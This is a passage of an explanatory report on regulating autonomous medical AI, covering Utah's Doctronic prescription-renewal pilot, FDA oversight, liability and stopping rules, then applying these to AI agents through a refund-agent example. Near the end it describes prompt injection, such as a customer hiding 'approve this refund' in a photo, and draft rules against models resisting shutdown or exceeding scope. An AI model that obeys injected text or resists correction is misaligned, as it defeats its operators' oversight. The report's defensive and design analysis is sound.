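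The link between recalls and missing clinical evidence is less certain than the 2025 letter alone suggests. Ren, Fraser and Caiani also conclude that devices missing information on clinical studies are more likely to be recalled, but their interval includes no effect and even a slightly lower risk. Both studies relied on what companies had made public, so a device tested thoroughly but described poorly would count as untested. Testing on patients plausibly catches faults before launch, but these studies can't show how many recalls it would prevent.

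Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in the first study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon. Or their products may have more users, who find more faults, since a serious defect can go unnoticed in a device that few people use.

The recall count also misses some faults. Lee and colleagues couldn't count software updates that fixed a problem if the company didn't label them as recalls. Of the recalls they found, 59% were still unresolved when the study ended, including 20 that had been open for more than three years. A spokesperson for the US Department of Health and Human Services told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers, even though they came from the FDA's own database.

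Injury reports seem to give some warning. Ren, Fraser and Caiani found that devices flagged by a tool that gathers safety reports had about four times the recall rate of other devices, though the interval around that estimate runs from 1.01 to 13.10. Devices with reports of incorrect use also had a higher estimated recall rate, but this could be due to chance.

### Which updates need new permission?

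An update can introduce a fault, as happened with the Control-IQ+ insulin software. Requiring a full FDA review of every update would reduce that risk but delay corrections. In 2022 Congress authorized a compromise, the predetermined change control plan, and the FDA finalized guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

The company submits the plan with the device. In it, the company lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one (including the scores a new version must reach), and assesses the risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. It can't release a version that fails the tests, and any change not on the list is subject to the usual rules for modified devices.

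The FDA illustrated the idea in 2019 with hypothetical software that monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. In the example, the plan allows the company to retrain the software to reduce false alarms without missing more real emergencies. If the new version passes the agreed tests, the company can release it. If the company then finds that the software can predict instability 15 minutes ahead and wants to advertise this, it has to return to the FDA, because the plan did not cover this new kind of prediction.

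How well the plan works depends on its tests. If the test patients are mostly young adults, a new version could get worse for older people and still pass. So although the plan reduces the number of faulty updates, the company still has to monitor the software after release.

Utah's contract with Doctronic has no equivalent list of permitted changes. Any amendment to the company's proposal needs the office director's written approval, but the contract doesn't say which of the regular updates to the software's safety parameters count as amendments. A plan modeled on the FDA's could let Doctronic reword its question about dizziness if the new version still escalated every patient in a fixed set of test cases. It could require new approval and a return to prospective review for any change that made the software escalate fewer patients taking apixaban.

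### Utah's 24-hour rule

Utah's newest pilots have an explicit stopping rule. It covers Nolla Health's acne software and Expect Fitness, an online program that will design pelvic floor exercises and care plans for women. According to the office's FAQ, the companies must report any critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours. A report immediately pauses autonomous operation, and a clinician must again review every case.

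A big advantage of this rule over a general power to intervene is that nobody has to prove the software was at fault before the pause begins. The service can also continue during the investigation. Patients wait longer but don't lose access altogether, whereas an insulin pump that shuts down leaves its user without treatment.

The rule still depends on somebody discovering the injury, and a company that learns of one six months later can't report it within 24 hours. The company also decides, at least at first, whether an event is severe enough to report, and if it reports one, it has to pay clinicians to review every case. The FAQ doesn't define "severe" or "critical", or specify who ends the pause or what evidence they need.

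Many small mistakes might never trigger the rule. In the earlier example, the software could make 30 faulty decisions in 6,000 without seriously injuring anyone. The FAQ says that a pilot can't advance if it misses a benchmark, but not that it goes back a stage. A second trigger could address this, for instance by returning the software to full review if agreement in the monthly samples fell below the level the company originally had to reach. With small samples, chance alone would sometimes set off this trigger, so the state would have to choose between some needless pauses and a slower response.

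A return to full review also requires enough reviewers. A service that issues 1,000 prescriptions a month would need clinicians to check almost 50 each working day. If the company had let most of its clinicians go, patients would have to wait. A delay matters little to someone who needs acne cream but a great deal to someone about to run out of blood pressure tablets. Any renewal service with such a rule ought therefore to keep doctors on call.

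Doctronic's older contract works more slowly. It requires the company to tell the office about harm it becomes aware of, but sets no 24-hour deadline. If the company doesn't meet its obligations, the office may request fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement ends if the office finds the plan inadequate. The Utah Code (2024) also allows agreements to include a "cure period", which gives a company time to correct a violation before it faces a penalty. The office gives 30 days as an example. This is reasonable for late paperwork, but action on a fault that could injure patients shouldn't have to wait until the period ends.

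### Has anyone stopped the software?

There is no public report that the 24-hour rule has ever been triggered, and so far it has had little to stop. The rule returns a company to full human review, so it has no effect on a company that is still under full review. On October 8, 2026, ASCO AI in Oncology reported that Expect Fitness hadn't started its pilot and that Nolla's had only just begun.

The closest Utah has come to a suspension was in April 2026, when 11 of the 14 members of the medical board signed a letter asking the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. The board only advises the state, and the Utah Department of Commerce refused, saying that the AI office had "absolute authority to modify or cancel the pilot" if it failed to meet safety benchmarks. The contract lets the office do this even if the pilot has met its benchmarks, and Doctronic can also end the agreement.

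The clearest correction in Utah so far, the removal of flecainide, followed public criticism and didn't come from monitoring. The criticism, which the office answered in its May memorandum, was possible because the state had published the formulary. No patient had to be harmed first. Sampling renewals probably wouldn't have revealed the problem quickly, because few people take the drug.

Manufacturers usually start device recalls themselves. The FDA can order one if it finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death, but it rarely has to. It probably wouldn't act in Utah, as *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the agency has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene in the state's renewal program. In practice, then, only the company and the state office that approved Doctronic's software could stop it quickly. A hospital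 that uses DERM or ChestLink can turn the software off itself and go back to having its own doctors read the images.

Turning the software off doesn't undo its earlier decisions. A patient whose prescription it wrongly renewed may still have up to 90 days of tablets at home. Doctronic promises in its proposal to log every decision point, so the company should be able to find everyone affected by a known fault. Somebody would then have to contact those patients, and a doctor would have to reassess each one.

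## Who may set the limits, and who answers for a wrong decision?

Utah's medical licensing board advises the state on who may practice medicine, but the state didn't consult it before letting Doctronic's software renew prescriptions in a pilot. The board's chair, family physician Alan Smith, says he and his colleagues learned of the pilot from the news in January 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). On April 20, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot.

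### The board's letter and the state's reply

The Utah Medical Licensing Board objected that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because the prescriber has to check for side effects and new drug interactions, adjust the dose if necessary and make sure the drug still works. The board also wanted people with medical backgrounds to review every such proposal before launch, and it accused the state of putting "AI or other financial motivations" before patient safety.

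Smith gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He says that when he sees patients after six months, their medical history or situation has often changed. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* adds that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for a checkup, so some patients could miss preventive care if they can easily renew online.

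The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day, mainly because a doctor was still approving every renewal. It said several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, the pilot included many of their suggestions, and the state had no financial interest in any company. The department also objected that the board had written its letter outside a meeting, saying Utah's open meetings law allows such letters to come only from public meetings.

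The board corrected that on May 21 by unanimously ratifying the letter in a public meeting, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). Eight doctors and three physician assistants had originally signed it, but one doctor and both of the board's public members hadn't. The public members explained why at the meeting, but the minutes don't record their reasons.

Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favors AI in medicine, attributes this kind of resistance mainly to health workers' economic fears. The split on the board fits his explanation, but clinicians also know more than the public about how a renewal can go wrong.

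The state and the company had reasons for going ahead. Zach Boyd, who heads the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that refills were an interesting public health problem and a chance to use the health workforce efficiently. After about three months, the office had no robust evidence of benefit, but it had heard from users and pharmacists who liked the round-the-clock service, the choice of languages and the convenience. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz hopes software will eventually take over enough routine work for doctors to manage thousands more patients than they do now.

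The state had the better argument on safety in April. A doctor was still checking every renewal, and the state would have lost the data if it had suspended the program. The board had a stronger objection to how the state had made the decision. None of the five AI specialists who oversee the program is a doctor. If the state had consulted the board before launch, its members could have objected to flecainide then.

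The dispute changed the process. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the board now has an AI working group that meets regularly with the office and comments on new proposals before the state approves them. The group can't block a pilot. It also has a heavy workload, since the state asked the board for help with about 40 new proposals.

### Why doctors' agreement didn't satisfy other doctors

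The consumer group Public Citizen backed the board's call for a suspension. The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members in internal medicine, made a narrower request. In a June letter, it urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe.

The College argued that agreement between the software and its reviewers doesn't by itself show that the software is safe. The software could match doctors in the reviewed cases and still miss serious problems in other kinds of patients, wrongly refuse renewals, or work less well for groups who already get worse care. The College wanted independent researchers to measure each of these failures directly, in varied clinics and with representative patients. It also saw the renewals that Doctronic's reviewers had objected to as a reason to keep doctors involved.

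A test could provide some of that evidence without putting anyone at risk if the software decided each case in the background and only a doctor's separate decision took effect. But it wouldn't show what happens to patients who would have had no doctor at all, the people Utah most hopes to help, so somebody would eventually have to test the software on its own.

### A doctor or a device?

In the United States, states license the people who practice medicine, and the FDA regulates the products they use. Software that renews a prescription by itself is a product doing a professional's job, so it could fall under both authorities or neither.

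Doctronic's executives consider their software part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Utah accepted this view and, according to Mondaq's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, set aside its rules on licensure, scope of practice, professional conduct and telehealth prescribing for the pilot. The position has some merit, because the FDA's methods work well for a program with one measurable task, such as grading photographs of the retina, but a chatbot can discuss any drug or symptom a patient brings up.

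However, federal law defines a device largely by its purpose, so a product intended for treating disease can be a device even if it is only code. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, concludes that the software meets the definition in the FDA's guidance documents. Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, favors licensing medical AI but objects to how Utah did it.

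The exemption for decision-support software doesn't seem to cover Doctronic's program, because it deals directly with patients, and in its second stage no professional would see the decision before it took effect. The FDA says its device policies still apply to software for patients or caregivers that meets the definition of a device.

The FDA relaxed its approach to decision support in guidance it issued on January 6, 2026, the same day Utah announced the pilot, and replaced on January 29. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a professional a single recommendation when only one option is "clinically appropriate", a term the agency doesn't define. That could help a program that advises a doctor to renew lisinopril, but it doesn't extend to one that sends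 the renewal to the pharmacy.

A second federal problem is that drug law allows a pharmacy to dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner licensed by law to administer it, and software has no license. Utah's pilots therefore send every prescription under a doctor's name and license.

Utah can't waive federal law, and its signed agreement with Doctronic (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) leaves the company subject to all of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FD&C Act)* explains that federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and that Congress has expressly barred some state requirements on the safety of devices. If the FDA decided that Doctronic's software was an unauthorized device, the agreement with Utah would not be a defense.

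### What the FDA has done

So far the FDA has not intervened in the pilot. It declined to comment early in 2026, and Mondaq notes that it has deferred to state frameworks before. In July a spokesperson said the FDA hadn't authorized any AI chatbot. Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had asked for permission. "We try not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side," Oskowitz told the Associated Press. One expert quoted by Law360 warned that if the FDA ignores the issue, some companies may make little real effort to follow federal rules.

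On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It proposes rating the risk of each function on two scales, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). One scale runs from giving information to taking action, such as prescribing a drug, without supervision. The other measures how much harm a wrong output could do. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat would rank below starting a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke, even with the same supervision.

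On these scales, Doctronic's second stage would rank at the top for autonomy. Where it fell on the other scale would depend on the drug, with allergy sprays near the bottom and apixaban much higher. A regulator using this method would probably not cover the whole formulary with a single permission.

The paper also suggests testing such devices much as the profession tests doctors, with benchmarks in place of board exams and a period of checking in real clinics similar to supervised practice. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterward. Doing so would bring the agency closer to Utah's method.

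The FDA says its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is neither draft nor final guidance, and the paper leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Some legal experts doubt the agency's authority over devices that do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), Covington expects formal policy to take months or years. Precedent suggests years, since the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and finalized its guidance on planned software changes only in December 2024.

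*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments and that the comment period closed on October 19. As of early December 2026, there was no public report of the FDA acting against Doctronic or authorizing its software.

### One wrong renewal

Suppose a patient takes apixaban to prevent clots. A hospital finds a bleeding ulcer and tells the patient to stop taking it, but the pharmacy records still show an active prescription. The patient asks for a renewal, mentions some stomach trouble and leaves out the hospital stay. The software should pass the case to a doctor, but it treats the stomach trouble as minor and renews the drug for 90 days. The pilot is in its second stage, so a doctor reviews the case only after the renewal, and by then the patient is back in the hospital with a serious bleed.

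A patient would most obviously sue Doctronic, because its software made the decision. The patient could claim that the company provided negligent care or that the software was a defective product. The product claim is less certain, since courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product.

When the pilot began, the company's terms of service tried to rule out such a claim. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) picked out three passages and proposed a remedy for each:

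| What the terms stated | What the office proposed |
|---|---|
| The company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" | Remove the clause and put nothing in its place |
| Using the service creates no doctor–patient relationship | Delete this for prescription renewals |
| Damages can't exceed $200 or six months of fees, whichever is greater | Exclude claims about renewals from the cap |

The office reasoned that Doctronic was in effect making the kind of judgment that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. Courts often refuse to enforce malpractice waivers, but an injured patient who reads one may never call a lawyer. Utah's contract with the company does not itself take away patients' legal remedies, but it doesn't stop the company from writing its own waiver.

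The office now says companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. The state's slides list clearer terms among the improvements to Doctronic's pilot, but the office's short list of changes to the contract doesn't include them.

The second possible defendant is the prescriber of record, the licensed doctor whose name is on the prescription. In the first stage the claim against the doctor is straightforward, because a doctor has reviewed and approved the case. In the second stage the doctor may never have heard of the patient. The office says the doctor approves such renewals through "the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". To win, the patient would probably have to show that the doctor approved an unsafe protocol or ignored signs that it was failing. A doctor who had supervised carefully might owe nothing, even if the renewal was wrong.

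This arrangement is still useful to the state because Utah can discipline a doctor or take away a license, which gives at least one person a strong reason to watch the software. But a doctor who answers for thousands of decisions a month can't examine each one, and could be blamed for a system the company controls.

The pharmacist is a less likely target. A pharmacist who overlooked an interaction with another drug on file might share the fault, but in this case the pharmacy's records show a valid prescription and no sign of the ulcer. The label saying that the renewal came from an AI system might make a pharmacist more careful, but it doesn't mention the ulcer.

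The insurer may matter most to the patient. Before enrolling anyone, companies in Utah must either insure themselves or hold malpractice insurance that explicitly covers decisions started by AI. The office's public summary gives no minimum amount. Self-insurance protects patients only if the company can pay claims, and health software companies can fail, as Babylon did.

Under Utah's fault rules, each defendant generally pays only for its own share of the fault, so the patient can't collect a bankrupt company's share from the doctor. If a jury set the damages at $400,000 and assigned 70% of the fault to the company, 10% to the doctor and 20% to the patient for leaving out the hospital stay, the doctor would owe $40,000, even if the company couldn't pay its $280,000.

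| | Company pays | Doctor pays | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company has enough insurance | $280,000 | $40,000 | $320,000 |
| Company is bankrupt and uninsured | Nothing | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| A court enforces a $200 cap for the company | $200 | $40,000 | $40,200 |

Utah, which approved the pilot, isn't in the table. The state's immunity law generally protects it from lawsuits over the permissions it grants, so the office that sets the limits usually doesn't have to pay damages when a limit turns out to be too loose.

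### The eye-disease company took the risk itself

Digital Diagnostics, which makes the retinopathy software once called IDx-DR, accepts liability by contract for the software's diagnoses. The family doctor who uses it usually can't check the result. Holding that doctor liable for a missed case would discourage clinics from using the software without making it more accurate. Since 2019, the American Medical Association has similarly held that developers of autonomous systems are best placed to manage this risk and should accept it.

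Accepting liability doesn't mean paying for every missed case, because a patient would need a legal basis for a claim, such as a fault in the software. In its trial the software missed about one in eight people with the disease while working as intended, and the FDA judged that acceptable. The clinic would probably remain responsible for its own mistakes, such as screening a pregnant patient against the instructions.

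Doctronic would find it harder to make the same promise because its insurer has much less evidence for setting a price. A retinopathy program produces one kind of answer from photographs of known quality, and a trial has measured how often it is wrong. Doctronic's renewal program handles 190 drugs and relies on what patients remember to tell it. This difficulty is a better reason to narrow the program's task than to leave the risk with the patient.

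Provider groups want the FDA to follow the same principle for generative AI. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that they asked the agency to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own products. The groups stand to benefit from this, but they are probably right about software that no doctor can check. When a doctor does approve each case, removing all of the doctor's liability would give the doctor less reason to review the case carefully.

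A patient injured by medical software may find it harder to sue if the software has premarket approval, which is the FDA's most demanding route. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that this approval blocks many state-law suits over a device's safety.

### Laws that let software decide, and laws that forbid it

A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act, would let AI prescribe drugs only if both the state authorized it and the FDA had approved or cleared the product. By April 2026 the bill hadn't made it out of committee.

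Texas and Wyoming are waiving rules for AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* reports that lawmakers in Idaho and Iowa have advanced bills that would license autonomous AI health care providers and require audits. Many such bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, whose founder, Joe Lonsdale, also co-founded the software company Palantir.

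Illinois, by contrast, has barred AI from making therapeutic decisions on its own in psychotherapy since August 2025, though licensed therapists may use it for administrative work. Such a ban is easy to understand and to enforce against a company that sells therapy, but it does less to limit a general chatbot that people use for the same purpose.

Under a California law in force since January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or reduce care for a health insurer on grounds of medical necessity. The law does not stop software from approving care. Treating the two decisions differently suits insurance, because a wrong denial can leave a patient untreated, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money.

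Prescription renewals carry the opposite risk, because a wrong approval can cause a bleed. When Doctronic's software declines to renew, the case goes to a doctor, but when it approves, the patient gets the drug. Copying California's rule into Utah would therefore put the human check on refusals, where it is least needed. A better general rule is to require a human check wherever a mistake would hurt the patient and nobody is likely to catch it later.

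A federal project aims to automate more difficult decisions than renewals, with the FDA involved from the start. In January 2026 the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds ambitious medical research, announced ADVOCATE, a program to develop an AI agent that helps manage heart failure and other heart disease around the clock, including changes to medication. The program also aims to develop a second AI system to supervise the agent. Developers are supposed to seek FDA authorization for the agent, whereas a company in Utah does a simpler version of the job under state permission.

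### Should software have a medical license?

Utah hasn't decided what should replace its temporary agreements. Its slides for the medical board list four possibilities, each in only a few words. The last column gives what looks like the main difficulty with each.

| Model | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative practice | AI works under a doctor's collaboration and oversight | One doctor may have to answer for more decisions than anyone can check |
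| Physician licensure | The FDA evaluates the software's training, the state monitors a "digital residency", and the licensing division enforces the rules afterward | It needs the FDA's cooperation |
| Clinical trial framework | Permission depends on evidence from structured, monitored trials | Trials are slow, and an update can make the results out of date |
| AI lifecycle management | Regulators track harm, bias and changes in performance for as long as the software is in use | Some faults come to light only after they have hurt someone |

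The models could be combined. Software might first pass a trial, then spend a year under a doctor's supervision, and after that undergo regular checks. Doctronic's agreement already has elements of the first and last.

Licensing is the most novel of the four. Bressman likes it because a license combines initial tests with ongoing supervision, which suits software that performs many tasks and keeps changing. But he thinks Utah is repeating an old mistake. American medical training varied widely until the Flexner Report of 1910 exposed the worst schools and prompted common standards. If each state wrote its own test for AI, companies could start in the state with the easiest one. Bressman wants national standards and a central authority, but he isn't sure the FDA wants the job.

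The comparison with a doctor's training has limits. A residency works partly because a young doctor who has treated many patients can usually recognize when something is unfamiliar. Bressman points out that AI models can do very well on exam questions and still invent facts, tell patients what they want to hear or behave unpredictably in practice. A digital residency would have to test for those failures specifically, which a large number of routine renewals wouldn't do.

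Another difference is that a fault in licensed software could reach every patient in the state on the same day, whereas a doctor's bad habit harms some of that doctor's patients. The state could also stop the software everywhere at once, which it can't do with a bad habit that many doctors share.

Discipline would also have to work differently. The threat of losing a license makes doctors careful because their living depends on it. Software has no income or reputation to protect, so fines, suspensions and claims would have to fall on the company. After its model passes the exam, a company can replace it in an afternoon, so a licensing law would have to specify when a new version must take the exam again.

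## Which of these methods would work for AI agents outside medicine?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model and tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or paying out money. A company that wants an agent to act without approval faces much the same choices as Utah or the FDA did. The medical cases suggest a seven-step procedure.

| Step | Medical case behind it |
|---|---|
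| Name one decision | IDx-DR decides only whether a patient needs an eye specialist, so a trial could measure how often it is wrong |
| List the permitted actions | Doctronic's software may renew a prescription but not start a drug or change the treatment |
| Exclude actions that nobody can undo | Nolla's software may prescribe acne creams but no pills, because a cream rarely does lasting harm |
| Put hard stops outside the model | Nolla's stop for severe acne relies on a score from the software itself, so a wrong score disables it |
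| Set the pass mark before testing | IDx discussed its targets with the FDA before the trial, whereas Doctronic's benchmarks had no numbers |
| Release in stages | Utah now counts each drug group separately, since safe antidepressant renewals show little about blood thinners |
| Fix the stopping rule in advance | In Utah's newest pilots, a report of severe harm brings back full human review before anyone has proved the software at fault |

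### A refund agent, worked through

Suppose staff at an online shop handle 10,000 refund requests a month, and the shop wants an agent to take over the easy ones. The decision is whether to refund one order under the shop's written policy. The agent may read the order and delivery record, question the customer, and either pay the refund or pass the request to staff.

An AI agent that handles refunds for a shop could be allowed to approve them but not to refuse them. A wrong approval costs the shop a little money, but a wrong refusal costs the customer, who may give up without complaining. Early automated insulin pumps had a similar limit, since they could suspend insulin delivery on their own but not increase it.

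The rule against irreversible actions is hard to apply to an agent that issues refunds, because a shop can rarely get the money back. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action itself, not on who authorized it. Requiring human approval therefore makes a wrong refund less likely but no easier to recover. If the shop excluded every irreversible action, the agent would have nothing to do, so the shop has to keep each mistake small enough that it can afford the loss.

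The shop therefore sets a cap of $100 per refund, $200 per customer in any 90 days and $12,000 a day in total. The $100 cap wouldn't be enough by itself, since a fraudster could claim $90 forty times. If the agent pays 6,000 refunds a month averaging $40, a normal day's total is about $8,000. The daily cap leaves room for busier days and limits how much the shop can lose in a day.

| Limit | When it applies |
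|---|---|
| Hard stop: the payment system blocks the refund and staff take over | The refund would exceed a cap or go to a different card; the order is over 90 days old; the customer's bank has opened a dispute; the account has a fraud warning |
| Escalation: the agent passes the request to staff | The customer reports an injury, mentions legal action or asks for a person; the customer's story conflicts with the delivery record; a message or photo contains instructions to the agent; the policy doesn't clearly cover the case |

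The hard stops use the shop's own records, which the agent can't edit, so nothing a customer types can switch them off. The escalation triggers depend on the agent understanding the customer, so they will sometimes fail.

An outsider could check the hard stops without running the agent. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's autonomy from its orchestration code, the program that runs the model and connects it to its tools. Reading that code could confirm that the agent can't pay a different card, but not whether it recognizes a customer who has been hurt.

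### Choosing the pass mark and the sample

If an employee needs three minutes to check a refund, checking all 6,000 takes 300 hours a month. At $25 an hour, that costs $7,500, or about 3% of the $240,000 the agent pays out. Human approval is therefore cheaper if more than about 3% of the refunds are wrong, assuming staff catch every mistake. The shop sets its pass mark at 2% to leave a margin.

In the first stage, staff decide every request without seeing the agent's answer. The shop then takes a random sample of 600 refunds the agent would have paid. A senior colleague uses the written policy to settle any disagreements between the staff and the agent, since the staff can be wrong too. The agent passes if at most 6 of the 600 are wrong and it would not have attempted any payment that a hard stop forbids.

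An agent that gets 2% of refunds wrong would pass this test only about 4% of the time, while one that gets 0.5% wrong would pass about 97% of the time. The shop could get similar confidence from 149 refunds with no mistakes, but the better agent would then fail more than half the time. At 200 refunds a day, the shop could collect 600 in three days, but it should spread them over at least eight weeks because some fraud comes to light only when a bank complains.

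Next the agent pays 600 refunds alone, and staff check them afterward, again allowing at most 6 mistakes. After that, staff check a random sample each month. The sample should be large enough to quickly reveal a rise in the share of wrong refunds to 4%, because at that rate mistakes would cost about $9,600 a month, more than human approval.

| Monthly sample | Wrong refunds that end autonomous payment | Chance of a false alarm in a month, if 0.5% are wrong | Chance of detecting a rise to 4% within a month |
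|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 or more | 1.4% | 77% |
| 300 | 6 or more | 0.4% | 98% |

The sample of 300 takes 15 hours a month and is worth the extra time. If it contains six wrong refunds, the shop would return to full human approval. Because a monthly count is slow, the shop should also return to full approval on the same day if a payment goes through that a hard stop should have blocked, or if the daily total reaches the cap. The total might reach the cap only because of a busy sale, but an unnecessary pause would do little harm here.

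The finance director, not the team that runs the agent, should decide when to restart it, after that team has explained the fault and the agent has passed the 600-refund test again. Until then, the shop needs about two full-time people to do the approvals. If it is short of staff, customers may wait a few days for $40. That delay is annoying but not dangerous, so the shop can use a sensitive stopping rule.

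### How the procedure compares with frameworks for agents

Several recent frameworks describe an agent's autonomy by the role it leaves to a person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels. At level 1 the user directs the work, and at level 2 the user and the agent share it. At level 3 the agent leads but consults the user. At level 4 the agent needs the user only to approve certain actions or clear obstacles, and at level 5 the user can only watch and, in an emergency, switch it off.

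"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" argues mainly that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so a developer can require even a very capable agent to ask before acting. This agrees with medical practice in Utah, which required a doctor to approve prescription renewals that Doctronic's software could have sent itself.

But the scale fits the refund agent badly. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which here is the customer, who should not be approving the refund. Medical software has the same problem, since a patient asks for the renewal and a doctor reviews it. Even if the shop's staff counted as the user, the agent would arguably be at level 4 whether they approved every payment or saw only the escalated cases. Medicine's most important step, the move from review beforehand to review afterward, would therefore not change the agent's level.

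This matters because others are building on the scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels and calls for more rigorous controls at higher ones. A level number can also mislead if the scale isn't named. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes another scale on which the AI is a "consultant" at level 2, while on Feng and colleagues' scale the user is the consultant, at level 3. A contract that permits "level 3 autonomy" needs to specify which scale it uses.

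Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and setting, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed. The FDA similarly tied IDx-DR to one camera. Doctronic's contract is weaker on this point, because an update doesn't restart the count of reviewed cases.

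The certificate would establish how much the agent involves its user. Evaluators would run the agent on a set of tasks without help, then gradually add help until its success rate reached a threshold. Feng and colleagues don't say how to choose the threshold, and a success rate counts every failure equally. IDx-DR had separate minimums for catching disease and for avoiding false alarms. A refund agent that wrongly paid 10% of requests would lose the shop $24,000 a month, whereas wrongly escalating 10% would be a nuisance.

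### Trust that grows without a test

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people hand over control when nobody sets stages for them. The company analyzed millions of interactions, including those with its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

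Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring the agent, and it argues against laws that would require a person to approve every action. It believes such laws would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells these agents, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the medical evidence partly supports its argument. Nobody could approve all 288 decisions an insulin pump makes each day, and clinicians in experiments often accepted a computer's wrong suggestions.

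However, medical regulators generally stopped requiring human approval after a test, whereas Claude Code's users stopped requiring it when they felt ready. The users may have been right, but the interruption rate can't confirm this because it doesn't show how many mistakes they missed. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may simply attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Planting known errors in the agent's work, as researchers did with mammograms, would measure how many the users catch.

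Anthropic also found that a person was involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Medicine does the opposite and sends the hard cases to a person. Anthropic explains that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. That is true, but it means that people supervise less of the work where mistakes are probably most likely.

Anthropic classified 0.8% of the 998,481 actions in its sample, or about 8,000, as irreversible, giving an email to a customer as an example. Claude did the classifying, often without seeing the wider system, and some of the actions may have been tests. The overall average matters little for the shop, because its agent's whole job is to pay money out.

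### Rules written into the model

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its MAI family of models. Several of its rules resemble scope limits. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that a model must stay within the bounds its operator sets and may not expand its goals. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) adds that autonomous work must have an agreed stopping condition, and that the model needs new authorization to continue past it. The model should also have only the access the job requires and disclose operations with lasting effects before it runs them.

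The draft has rules for two dangers that hardly arise with an insulin pump. If a model delegates work to other agents, their limits must be at least as strict as its own. Text that the model finds in files, web pages or tool output has no authority by default. This would help the shop if a customer hid the words "approve this refund" in a photo.

Under Microsoft's draft code of conduct, a model should fail at its task rather than break the rules, and Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that it must never resist correction or shutdown. These are sensible aims, but they work only if the model has been trained successfully to follow them. By contrast, a payment system that blocks refunds over $100 enforces that limit however the model behaves.

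Microsoft isn't yet training models on the draft. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the company planned a revision for late 2026 that would guide its models from 2027. Hennis advises buyers to treat the code as evidence about a model rather than as a control, which seems right. The draft makes whoever deploys a model responsible for using it appropriately, so a shop that built its agent on such a model would still have to choose its own caps, pass mark and stopping rule.

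### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

The refund agent suits this procedure because it resembles medical software. It makes one decision per case, its decisions can be checked against the written policy, and a trained person can take over within minutes. Many agents have none of these advantages.

An agent that builds a website may take hundreds of actions, and Feng and colleagues warn that simple errors can compound. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and nobody corrects its mistakes, it will finish a 50-step task without an error only about 60% of the time. That estimate is too pessimistic for work that agents can test, such as code, because they notice and fix some of their errors. Reviewers could keep the number of checks manageable by reviewing only actions that affect the outside world, such as payments, messages, deletions and changes to a live website.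 But reviewing these actions one at a time would miss cases where each looks harmless and the whole sequence does damage.

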